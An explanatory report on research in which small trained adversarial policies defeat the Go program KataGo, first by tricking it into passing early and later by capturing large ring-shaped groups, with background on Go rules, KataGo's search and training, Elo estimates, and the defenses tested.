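# Adversarial policies that defeat superhuman Go programs

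## Go, KataGo and how a program's strength is measured

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to defeat one particular opponent, whether or not it plays well against anyone else. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained two such policies against KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to download. The more effective one won over 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo outplays human professionals, but it lost to human amateurs. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against such attacks, and newly trained attackers beat all three. Several people worked on both papers, some of them at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute.

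Following the attacks takes a little Go, some idea of how KataGo picks its moves, and some care about what a playing-strength rating measures.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, starting with Black. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture and remove them. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent by the end.

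Capture depends on liberties, the empty points directly next to a stone along the grid lines. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of an empty board, three on the edge and two in the corner. Stones of one colour on adjacent points form a group, also called a string or chain, and share their liberties. Diagonal neighbours do not connect. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, and a group of fifty stones in atari is in as much danger as a single stone in atari.

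A group is permanently safe, or alive, if it has two eyes, meaning two separate empty spaces inside it. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both spaces, but the first stone placed in either one would have no liberties. The rules in the British Go Association's *How to Play* forbid such self-capture. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes and living enemy stones have cut it off and surrounded it, even if it still has several liberties and stays on the board until the end of the game.

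A trapped group without two eyes can still escape if one of the enemy groups surrounding it also lacks two eyes and it captures that group first. The two sides then race to fill each other's liberties, and a side that falls behind by a single move can lose all its stones in the race. Sometimes neither side can make the next move without losing its own group, so both groups stay on the board. Players call this seki.

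Without a further rule, some captures could repeat forever. Black takes a white stone, White retakes, and the board is back where it was. The ko rule prevents this by requiring White to play elsewhere before recapturing. Many rule sets add a superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Positional superko forbids repeating any arrangement of stones, while situational superko forbids it only when the same player would be next to move. Superko rarely comes up in ordinary play, but it can prevent a recapture that a player was relying on.

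White gets bonus points, known as komi, for moving second, usually around seven. To even a game between players of different strength, the weaker player can take Black and start with up to nine handicap stones on the board, one for each grade of difference.

A player who sees nothing left to gain may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. People normally then agree on which groups are dead, remove them, and count what is left. If they disagree, they play on to settle it. Computers need a scoring rule that doesn't depend on agreement. *The game of Go* (2014), by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, provides one in a set of ten short rules that have become a standard for Go programs. Each player scores one point for every stone of her own colour, plus one for every empty point from which a path of empty points leads only to her own colour. Dead stones stay on the board and count, unless the players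 have adopted an optional amendment that lets them agree on removals.

Suppose Black has walled off a corner of 60 points, and inside it is a single white stone that cannot escape capture. Two people would remove the stone and give Black 60 points. Under the basic Tromp-Taylor rules, the 59 empty points connect to both colours, so neither side gets them, and White gets a point for the stone. Black goes from 60 points ahead in that corner to one point behind. Black can avoid this by capturing the stone before passing. The extra moves don't lower Black's score, because a stone in one's own area scores the same as an empty point there.

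KataGo's version of these rules reduces the difference slightly by removing enemy stones from provably safe territory before scoring. Under KataGo's official rules, a group is "pass-alive" if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row, and a region is pass-alive territory only if all its points, or all but one, touch a pass-alive group. This covers tight spaces but not a big open corner like the one in the example, so the white stone there would still count. Wang and colleagues played all their games under this modified version, with komi fixed at 6.5.

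### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network that quickly evaluates a position with a search that looks ahead. Its creator, Wu, described it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). The design follows that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go.

The network's input is 18 yes-or-no maps of the board. Some show the positions of the stones and the last five moves. Others show facts that take little computation to derive, such as which stones have exactly one, two or three liberties, which moves the ko and superko rules forbid, and which areas are pass-alive. The network is convolutional, meaning that most of its layers update each point using only nearby points, so information spreads across the board layer by layer. Wu added a few pooling layers that average features over the entire board and feed the result back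 into the network, because some Go tactics, such as ko, link distant parts of the board.

KataGo chooses moves using two outputs of its neural network. The policy head gives every legal move a probability, roughly its chance of being the move a search would favour. The value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. With search switched off, KataGo more or less plays the move with the highest policy probability.

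With search on, it builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, by a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. Each pass down the tree, or playout, starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it comes to one that is not. It adds that new position, the network evaluates it, and the evaluation goes into the running average of every position on the path above. At each step down, the program takes the move c with the highest score by this formula:

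score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(total playouts through all the moves) ÷ (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated so far after move c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, and N(c) is the number of playouts already used on c. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second is an exploration bonus that is large for moves the policy head rates highly and shrinks as those moves receive more playouts.

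This example of one step uses invented numbers and treats value simply as the chance of winning. The search has made 100 playouts, and the square root of 100 is 10.

| Move | V | P | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 70 | 0.077 | 0.677 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 24 | 0.132 | 0.682 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.079 | 0.579 |
| D | 0.398 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.409 |

Move A has the highest average, but the search picks B because it has visited B less, which makes B's score slightly higher. Suppose the new position after B is evaluated at only 0.40. B's average then drops to 0.544, its score drops to about 0.672, and the next playout goes to A.

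The policy head gives move D almost no probability. D has no playouts to average, so KataGo uses the average for the current position, here about 0.58, minus a deduction that grows with the share of the policy already explored. If nothing else changed, this low starting value and a tiny bonus would keep the search from trying D for something like 30,000 playouts, even if D were the winning move. Because the network's output guides the search, a search of hundreds or thousands of positions can miss something that a person would see at once.

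When the playouts run out, KataGo chooses its move based on how many playouts each candidate received, usually picking the one with the most. At points in the tree where the opponent is to move, the search applies the same formula in reverse to find the reply that is worst for KataGo. The probabilities for these replies also come from KataGo's own network, so the search in effect assumes an opponent that plays like KataGo.

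The papers measure search in visits, the number of positions that the program examines before each move. One visit means no search. According to FAR.AI's summary of the second paper, *Beyond the Board*, the program plays better with more visits.

### How KataGo learned

KataGo learned from games against itself, starting from random moves and with no human games to copy. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce a quantity with two main parts:

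loss = −1.5 × log(probability given to the actual result) − Σ π(m) × log(probability given to move m)

A small penalty also keeps the network's weights from growing large. The first part of the loss trains the value head to predict who won the game. The second trains the policy head to predict π(m), the share of playouts that the search gave to move m. Because the search usually improves on the raw policy, copying it makes the policy better, which in turn improves the search. Training consists of repeating this loop millions of times.

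During self-play the program mixes random noise into the policy at the top of the search tree, with a weight of one quarter, so that it sometimes considers moves like D. In Wu's first long run it searched deeply on a quarter of its turns (600 positions at first, later 1,000) and quickly on the others, and it kept only the deep searches as training data. The quick searches let it play more games, which gave the value head more results to learn from, since each game provides only a single win or loss.

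For the same reason, Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and which player will end up owning each point on the board. These predictions play no part in choosing moves, but errors in the ownership prediction show where on the board things went wrong, which the game's result alone does not. Wu found that training without these extra targets took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

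That first run lasted 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips and used about 513 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of work by one chip). The resulting program was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, which Facebook had trained on 2,000 V100s. Wang and colleagues attacked a much later and larger network from 2022, with the file name b40c256-s11840935168, which came from a run that volunteers continued on their own computers. Nobody logged the volunteers' total computing time, so Wang and colleagues estimated it from the last stretch of private training, which had taken 6,730 GPU-days and produced 1.23 billion rows of training data. The 2022 network had learned from 2.90 billion rows, which would take 15,881 GPU-days at the same rate. They treat this as a minimum because the volunteers' runs used bigger networks and deeper searches per row, though they concede that more reuse of stored calculations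 could in principle offset the extra computation.

### Elo ratings and the word "superhuman"

Go players and programs both get Elo ratings, in which only differences matter. A player rated d points above an opponent is predicted to win a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. A 200-point lead means about three wins in four, and a 400-point lead about ten in eleven.

KataGo has no official rating among human professionals, and a single number would mean little because its strength depends so heavily on visits. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating by linking match results. They began with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals while searching 80,000 positions per move. They inferred that it would win at least 90% of games against the best human, who was then rated 3,845 on goratings.org, and so rated it at 4,245 or more. ELF's final version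 was about 150 points stronger, which raised the estimate to 4,395, and Wu's original network was about as strong as that version.

The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against a network comparable to Wu's original searching 1,600 positions per move, which puts it 823 points lower. Going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits raised the older network's rating by roughly 834 points. Subtracting both from 4,395 gives the 2022 network without search a rating of about 2,738, the level of a weak professional.

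Search raises the estimated rating quickly. With eight visits it is about 3,063, inside the world's top 500. The 2022 network passes the best humans beyond roughly 128 visits, and at 512 its rating is near 4,500. At that rating, the formula predicts that it would win about 98 of every 100 games against the top player of the day. Human ratings have not changed enough since then to affect this comparison. Go Ratings listed Shin Jinseo, the top player, at 3,863 for a game in May 2024. KataGo's networks kept improving, and Tseng and colleagues estimated that the December 2023 network becomes superhuman at 64 visits.

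The first step in this chain of estimates is probably the weakest. Twenty wins out of twenty statistically guarantee a win rate of only about 83%, and using that rate in the formula would lower every figure in the chain by about 120 points. That would not change the conclusion at 512 visits, but it might at around 128. The no-search estimate also has an independent check. Volunteers had run a slightly older network without search on the online server KGS, where it ranked about level with a top-100 European player. Online ranks are a rough guide, since people may play carelessly, cheat, or study a bot and return with a plan to beat it.

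Every step in the chain also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a margin that the ratings predict. Elo cannot represent any other pattern because it gives each player one number. So "superhuman" here means superhuman against opponents who play ordinary good Go, and some players dispute whether the word fits a program that loses to the attacks.

### Exploitability and the rules of attack

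Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a game without transitivity. Paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, yet rock beats scissors, so the three can't be ranked. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that real games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger, so such loops should mostly disappear at the top. Their own results go against this argument, because the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats human professionals, yet human amateurs beat the adversary.

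A player can be judged by its rating against typical opponents or by its exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent would gain against its strategy, beyond what perfect play by both sides would give. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, perfect play yields an average of 0. Someone who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper, so that strategy has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. Someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each loses 0.25 per round on average to the same opponent. Only an even mix of all three has an exploitability of zero. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing strategy, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

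Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute the best possible opponent for a program. But any opponent that does well gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an adversary that wins 97 games in 100, playing each colour half the time, gains 0.94 per game on average, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.94. A program can have a very high Elo rating and still have an exploitability close to the maximum. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge on an unexploitable strategy, but the versions used in practice leave weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

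A win over a Go program means little unless we know what the attacker was allowed to do. Lan and colleagues (2022), for example, got KataGo to play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two chosen moves to the board, which no real opponent can do. Wang and colleagues allow the adversary only to place stones legally or pass, as any player can. The victim is fixed, so its network does not learn from its losses while the attacker trains. The attacker has gray-box access, which means it can run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but cannot see the weights or use them to calculate how to change the output. This is a realistic assumption for a program like KataGo, since anyone can download a copy and query it as often as they like.

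Someone could beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer, or by letting it search more deeply, without learning anything about KataGo's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore report how much compute an adversary takes to train and run, as well as how often it wins. They also look for the rock-paper-scissors loop as a sign that the adversary has found a specific flaw. Their first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, about 0.13% of the estimated training compute for the 2022 network.

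## How KataGo was tricked into passing

The first successful attack on KataGo, from November 2022, got the program to end games that it could easily have won. Similar attacks had already worked on simulated robots and on a replica of AlphaZero.

### Earlier attacks

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play to compete in penalty shootouts, sumo wrestling and You Shall Not Pass, a game in which a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

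Freezing the victim turns a two-player contest into a one-player problem. The adversary picks an action, the victim's fixed policy picks another, and the simulator works out what happens next. From the adversary's side, the victim is just part of the environment, like gravity. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then look for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

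where r is the reward at each time step and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The only reward came at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

Gleave and colleagues showed that the adversary was winning through what the runner saw, not by blocking well in some unusual way. They hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner won 99% of episodes against the adversary, but it did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of the time, up from 47% when the runner could see it. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of episodes in this game, so strange behaviour rarely beat the runner unless it had been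 optimized to do so.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary no longer played well against the ordinary blocker. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners and found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over them.

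These robots were far less capable than people, so better-trained systems might not have had the same weakness. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate exploitability*, tested a stronger victim, a replica of AlphaZero. They trained an opponent with AlphaZero's own procedure, but had the opponent's search predict the victim's replies using the victim's policy. This adversary won 90% of its Go games when the replica played without search, and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

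How impressive that is depends on the replica's strength, which nobody outside DeepMind could test because the program is proprietary. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating from chains of published match results. Starting from GNU Go, an old free program, they got about 3,174, roughly 300th in the world. Starting from Pachi, a stronger free program, they got 3,419 or 3,813, depending on how much search Pachi used. A third chain, through the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, put the replica slightly above Lee. The estimates differ by more than 600 points, and the replica may or may not have been superhuman.

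In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for positions that Go programs misplay, rather than training an opponent to beat the programs. They used the added moves described earlier, choosing ones that should leave the best next move unchanged. Amateur players helped check the results, and 90% of the examples did lead the program to play an obviously inferior move.

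A hand-made position of this kind also inspired the KataGo project. Michael Dennis, who worked on both the robot paper and the Go paper, built a board on which Black has several unconnected columns of stones next to a large white group. If White plays between two columns, Black connects them. If White plays elsewhere, Black connects any two columns. By following this strategy, Black always joins the columns into one wall and captures the white group. When KataGo played both sides from this position, it lost 40% of the games as Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that the strategy is hard for KataGo because it takes many moves and a single missed reply ruins it. But KataGo might never let a real game reach such a position.

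### Training an adversary for KataGo

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training code. In self-play, a network plays both sides of every game and learns from both. In their version, which they call victim-play, the adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from the positions where it is the adversary's turn. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo rather than beat it.

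The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels each, while KataGo's 2022 network has 40 blocks with 256 channels each. The number of weights in a block grows roughly with the square of the number of channels, so the adversary has about a fiftieth as many weights as the KataGo network.

The adversary's training starts from random weights. Gray-box access does not include the victim's weights, so the adversary cannot begin as a copy of KataGo. Wang and colleagues also wanted a random start because a network with no learned strategy explores more and may find weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might just become slightly stronger at ordinary play.

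A random network, however, loses nearly every game against a strong one and learns very little from its losses about how to win. KataGo's extra training targets, such as the final owner of each point, help somewhat, because the network can learn to predict them even from lost games. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. They picked six of the networks that KataGo's developers have released from throughout its training: checkpoints 127, 200, 300, 400, 469 and 505, the last of which is the 2022 network. All six played without search, and the adversary moved on to the next one once it was winning more than half its games.

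Checkpoint 127 was the strongest of KataGo's 20-block networks, which take less compute to run than the 40-block ones. It was also a very easy first opponent. In later tests without search, it lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed whenever passing would win. An adversary could therefore beat it after learning little more than when to pass, which probably made the hardest stage of training much easier than it sounds.

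### Predicting the victim's replies

The adversary also searches before each move, with 600 visits during training. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search assumes that the opponent uses the same network as the searcher. This works in self-play, but the adversary needs to predict KataGo's actual moves, including its mistakes.

Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS) uses two networks, the adversary's and the victim's. It picks the adversary's moves with much the same formula as KataGo, and uses the victim's network at positions where the victim is to move. The simpler form, A-MCTS-S, samples the victim's move at random using the probabilities from the victim's policy head.

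An example with invented numbers shows how A-MCTS-S differs from an ordinary search. Suppose the adversary considers a move to which KataGo has two possible replies. If KataGo passes, the adversary passes too and wins. If KataGo captures a certain stone, the adversary loses. KataGo's policy head gives the pass a probability of 0.95 and the capture 0.05. An ordinary search soon concentrates on the capture, values the adversary's move at close to zero and drops it. In A-MCTS-S, about 95 of every 100 playouts through this position follow the pass, so the move gets a value of about 0.95 and the adversary plays it.

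This is a perfect model of a victim that plays without search. If KataGo searches, it may find the capture every time, and then the 0.95 is badly wrong. The second form, A-MCTS-R (R for recursive), runs a complete search for the victim at every position in the tree where the victim is to move. It predicts a searching victim much better but multiplies the computation by the number of visits the victim uses. For example, an adversary searching 600 positions and simulating a 100-visit victim has to examine about 60,000 extra positions per move.

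Wang and colleagues trained with the form that needs less compute and used the recursive form only in tests, mostly to see how much a better prediction of the victim's moves would help. A variant called A-MCTS-S++ needs only a little more compute than the first form. It averages the victim's policy over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does by default.

Most of this method was close to what Timbers and colleagues had done. The main differences were the recursive search and the use of older networks in the curriculum. In the first version of their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues conceded that the method was not a major conceptual breakthrough, but argued that the results were striking largely because the attack was simple.

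### What the adversary did

After 34 million training steps, which took 20.4 GPU-days, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network playing without search.

The adversary claimed a small territory in one corner, let KataGo have nearly everything else, and scattered stones across KataGo's area that KataGo could easily have captured. KataGo passed before capturing them all, the adversary passed in reply, and the game ended. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the adversary's corner counted in full, while its remaining stones kept KataGo's much larger area from counting as territory.

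Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three, in which it did not pass. In every game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

The prediction was reasonable in the sense that KataGo could have captured most of the scattered stones and won by a huge margin if play had continued. But once KataGo passed, the adversary could end the game by passing too, and the score was then counted with those stones still on the board.

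The adversary's own small network evaluated these positions almost perfectly. Its score predictions had a mean squared error of 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo's, which correspond to typical errors of about 2 and 223 points. Its predicted win rate was 98.6%, and its actual win rate was 98.8%. A neural network of this type can clearly learn to evaluate such positions with enough training examples. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged the positions because they look very different from anything in its self-play games.

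The adversary was not good at Go in general. One of the researchers, a novice weaker than 20 kyu (a beginner's grade), played two games against it, one with each colour, and won both overwhelmingly. The adversary may have been handicapped because its search predicted KataGo's replies rather than the novice's. But better predictions would probably not have changed much, since the strategy depends on the opponent passing too soon, and even a novice knows not to do that.

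The adversary had become specialized to one version of KataGo. By the end of training, its win rate against checkpoint 127, the weakest network in the curriculum, had dropped to about 22%. An adversary trained specifically against checkpoint 127 did better against that network than against the stronger 2022 one. The networks all tended to pass too early, but they seem to have had different triggers.

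### Whether a simpler trick would do

In these games, the adversary appears to take a corner, scatter stones over the rest of the board and wait. Wang and colleagues wrote four simple programs to test whether that was the strategy. One played random legal moves as close to the edge as possible, one filled the board in a spiral, one played anywhere at random, and one mirrored its opponent's moves across the diagonal. All of them passed if KataGo had passed and a second pass would win the game.

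The edge program did best, winning 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network without search. These programs' wins were usually due to komi, and they almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

The novice also tried to copy the adversary's style by hand and could not get KataGo to pass at the right moment, at least with the settings used in the experiments. So the trained adversary must have been doing something more precise than is apparent from its games. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not establish, that the exact pattern of stones may matter, just as an almost invisible change to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it.

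A cruder version of the trick worked against older networks, as the results for checkpoint 127 show. Further self-play apparently made KataGo much harder to fool this way but did not remove the problem.

### A little search stops it

KataGo normally plays with search, and even a little search makes the pass attack much less effective. The adversary, using 200 visits and the less compute-intensive form of A-MCTS, won all 160 test games against the 2022 network without search. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15.3%. Giving the adversary more visits did not help.

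The recursive form did better at low visit counts, since it predicted what KataGo's short search would find. It won 87.8% of games against KataGo at 8 visits, a setting strong enough for the world's top 500 by the estimates in the previous section. Its win rate fell to 8% at 16 visits, and the attack no longer worked at 32 or more.

Search likely prevents this mistake because two consecutive passes end a game of Go. If a search tries a pass and then a pass in reply, it reaches a final position, where it can count the actual score instead of relying on the value head's mistaken estimate. Looking two moves ahead is enough to detect the loss if the search visits that line a few times, but KataGo doesn't look ahead when it plays without search.

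In the first version of the paper, the adversary did far better against search. It won 80% of games against KataGo at 32 visits using the form of A-MCTS that takes less compute, and 54% against KataGo at 64 visits when the adversary used 4,096. This supported the abstract's claim that the attack worked more than half the time against a nearly superhuman KataGo. For the second version, Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with settings closer to those of actual matches and got the much lower figures above.

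The later figures are more reliable, and they make the pass attack a narrower result than it first appeared. The attack almost always wins against a program of weak professional strength, but it already fails against versions of KataGo that are still well below the level of the best humans.

### The dispute over the rules

An obvious objection is that KataGo really won these games, because human players would have removed the adversary's scattered stones and given KataGo nearly everything outside the corner. On this view, the adversary exploited a technicality in a scoring rule made for computers, and its wins are not evidence of how well KataGo plays Go.

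Wang and colleagues answer that these were KataGo's own rules. The program trained by self-play under many rule sets, which differed in how they handled ko, self-capture and scoring, and with a randomly varied komi. The modified Tromp-Taylor rules used in the attack were the most common in training, or tied for most common. The network also receives the current rules as input, so it has the information it needs to adapt its play to them. Under every rule set, the game ends with automatic scoring, and the players never discuss which stones are dead.

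KataGo also has optional settings for playing against people, who find it tiresome when an opponent captures every dead stone. One of them, friendlyPassOk, makes the program more likely to pass when the game looks settled. Wang and colleagues turned these settings off, so they did not cause KataGo's passes.

With friendlyPassOk turned on, the novice copied the attack by hand and beat a KataGo bot on the KGS server by 18.5 points under Tromp-Taylor rules. The bot played without search and was ranked 8 dan, near the top of the amateur scale. The objection that the win was a technicality is fair for that game, because someone had set up the bot to pass early on the assumption that its opponent would play reasonably. With the option off, the novice's attempts failed, and only the trained adversary could get KataGo to make the mistake.

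KataGo's habit of passing may still be somewhat human-like. Part of its training used territory scoring, which counts surrounded empty points and captured stones but not a player's own stones on the board. Under such rules, a player usually gains nothing by capturing stones that are already dead, and passing is often correct. The habit may have carried over to rules under which passing loses the game. It would still be a mistake there, since the network's input includes which kind of scoring is in use.

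The objection is partly right. The adversary never outplayed KataGo in a fight, and a Go player can reasonably find the games uninteresting. But KataGo was trained to win under these rules, and its value head, which estimates the chance of winning, should not have put that chance above 99.5% in positions KataGo had just lost under the same rules.

### A rule against early passes

Wang and colleagues also tested whether passing caused the losses. They changed KataGo's code so that, after its search, the program gives passing a probability of zero. Since nobody can finish a game without passing, KataGo may still pass if it has no legal moves, or if all its legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. The code identifies this territory with an exact algorithm that David Benson published in 1976, so the result doesn't depend on the network.

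This forces KataGo to keep playing in any area that is not yet provably safe, and to capture the stray stones that previously made it lose.

The adversary lost all 1,600 games against the 2022 network with this rule, even though KataGo still played without search. The same network had lost 1,047 of 1,048 games without the rule, so its early passes must have caused those losses. The simple programs also lost, apart from a rare win by the one that mirrored its opponent.

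The rule makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents. It also depends on a person knowing what the weakness is and on Go having a mathematical test for safe territory. Most weaknesses in most programs will not come with such a test.

The rule also introduced a new blunder, which Wang and colleagues described in a later version of the paper. It occurs in seki, where neither side can fill a shared liberty without losing its own group. Both players should leave the position alone and eventually pass. But the shared liberties are not pass-alive territory, so KataGo cannot pass under the rule while it can still legally play on one of them. Since its opponent can pass, KataGo eventually runs out of useful moves elsewhere and has to play into the seki, losing its own group.

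The rule kept KataGo from acting on its network's mistaken estimates by passing, but it did not change the network or the estimates. When Wang and colleagues ran their training method again against the protected program, it produced a second adversary that won by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones, without needing KataGo to pass.

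## How KataGo loses a ring of stones

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large cyclic group, which is a group that loops round and joins itself, and then surrounds and captures it. The objection about scoring rules doesn't apply to these games, because the stones come off the board during play and KataGo would lose under any rules. The attack still works when KataGo searches far more than it needs to beat the best humans. Researchers later trained other attackers that use rings, so this report calls this one the original cyclic adversary.

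### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur who worked on the paper, annotated a typical game for *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the rule against early passes. The adversary played White with 600 visits. It was an older version, from 498 million steps into a training run of 545 million.

White's opening moves were poor. By move 9, KataGo's value head estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine thought a strong human would also have had a large advantage in that position.

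At move 20, White began building a square group of four stones in one quadrant, where they would normally be considered dead. Pelrine saw this tactic consistently in the adversary's games. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps White later, because KataGo often leaves a move unanswered in an area where it is already strong.

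From move 74, White brought the four dead stones back into play. Black's stones in that part of the board had begun to form a loop, and over more than 100 moves White closed a wall around it. The completed ring had white stones inside and outside, but for a long time Black had simple ways to save it.

KataGo, playing Black, had its last chance to save the ring at move 189. A stone on one particular point would have saved it, and Black would have gone on to win by a huge margin. Pelrine thought any human of KataGo's normal strength would easily find such a move, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find it too. KataGo played elsewhere and could not recover. The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

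KataGo's estimates in these games usually stay above 99% until very late, then collapse, often just one move before the capture. In another annotated game, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at 250, above 99% at 254, below 1% at 266, 99% at 268 and below 1% at 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. The two sides were fighting a ko at the time, which may explain the swings, because a threat elsewhere on the board delays the capture by a couple of moves and could put it too far ahead for the search to find. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

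The network probably misjudges rings because it counts some of their liberties more than once. Training also gave it few chances to learn to judge them correctly. In a comment on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator estimated that large rings not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

### Win rates

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, always with 600 visits, against the 2022 network at four levels of search.

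| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passes | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | on | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | off | 50 | 72% |

The adversary also beats KataGo with the passing rule off, so it isn't exploiting some odd behaviour that the rule caused. It trained only against KataGo with the rule on, but at 4,096 visits it did slightly better without the rule, winning 973 of 1,000 games.

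At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as much search when it beat the professionals. The win rates at the two highest settings come from only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure (36 wins) is about 58% to 84%. KataGo also had to split the largest searches across 1,024 parallel threads, which makes each visit somewhat less useful. Even so, the adversary's win rate at these settings is clearly lower than at 4,096 visits.

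The adversary usually wins or loses by a large margin. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, has ten sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, seven by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board while it sets the trap, so it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes. It can play on boards from 7 by 7 upwards, but it makes rings and wins games only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

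Pelrine looked at ten games that the older version had lost against KataGo at 1,600 visits. In every game, it had made a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but it played elsewhere and KataGo saved the group. In the other six, KataGo broke through the wall by capturing part of it or connecting the ring to another group. KataGo's search may have found the danger, but Pelrine noted that the same moves would be natural for any player tidying up a game that was already won.

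The adversary missed some captures because it predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. If the policy head gives the saving move a low probability, the adversary's search finds little advantage in capturing immediately, but KataGo does search and may play that move next.

The same thing happened at a million visits. The adversary lost nine of those 50 games, but in five of the nine it had reached a position that it could have won by force. Wang and colleagues returned to the last such position in each game and had the adversary use the recursive form of A-MCTS, which simulates KataGo's search. The adversary found the right move in three of the five positions with 100 simulated visits, and in all five with 100,000. The 82% figure therefore probably understates what the same network could do with a better model of its opponent. More search by the adversary does not replace a better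 model. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own.

### From ko fights to rings

With the new rule on, checkpoint 127 was no longer an easy first opponent, so Wang and colleagues started the second adversary against checkpoint 39, a much earlier KataGo network the same size as the adversary's own. The curriculum went through eleven networks without search, ending with the 2022 network, and then raised that network's search in stages from 2 visits to 131,072. To move on, the adversary had to win more than half its games in most of the no-search stages, and three-quarters once KataGo was searching.

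For a while, the method did not seem to work. In the discussion under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the project, one of the researchers recalled that the team considered cancelling the run but let it continue, mainly because some of their chips were idle. A few days later, the adversary's win rate jumped.

To find out what the adversary had learned, the team sampled games about every tenth of the training run, five against each of four versions of KataGo, and Pelrine looked for patterns. In all the games he examined, the adversary's wins came from a key capture that KataGo had misjudged, never simply from KataGo playing too cautiously.

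Early in training, the adversary beat checkpoint 39 without any strategy that Pelrine could describe. KataGo's early networks seem to have misjudged liberties in many kinds of position when playing without search.

By about 220 million steps the adversary was regularly beating checkpoint 127 and the 2022 network without search, and it now had a recognizable method. It got KataGo to build one very large group with few liberties, and surrounded this group with ko fights and single white stones in atari. Often, when the group was down to two liberties, KataGo filled one to make sure that two parts of the group stayed connected. This left the group with a single liberty, which the adversary took. The group was sometimes a ring, but usually not.

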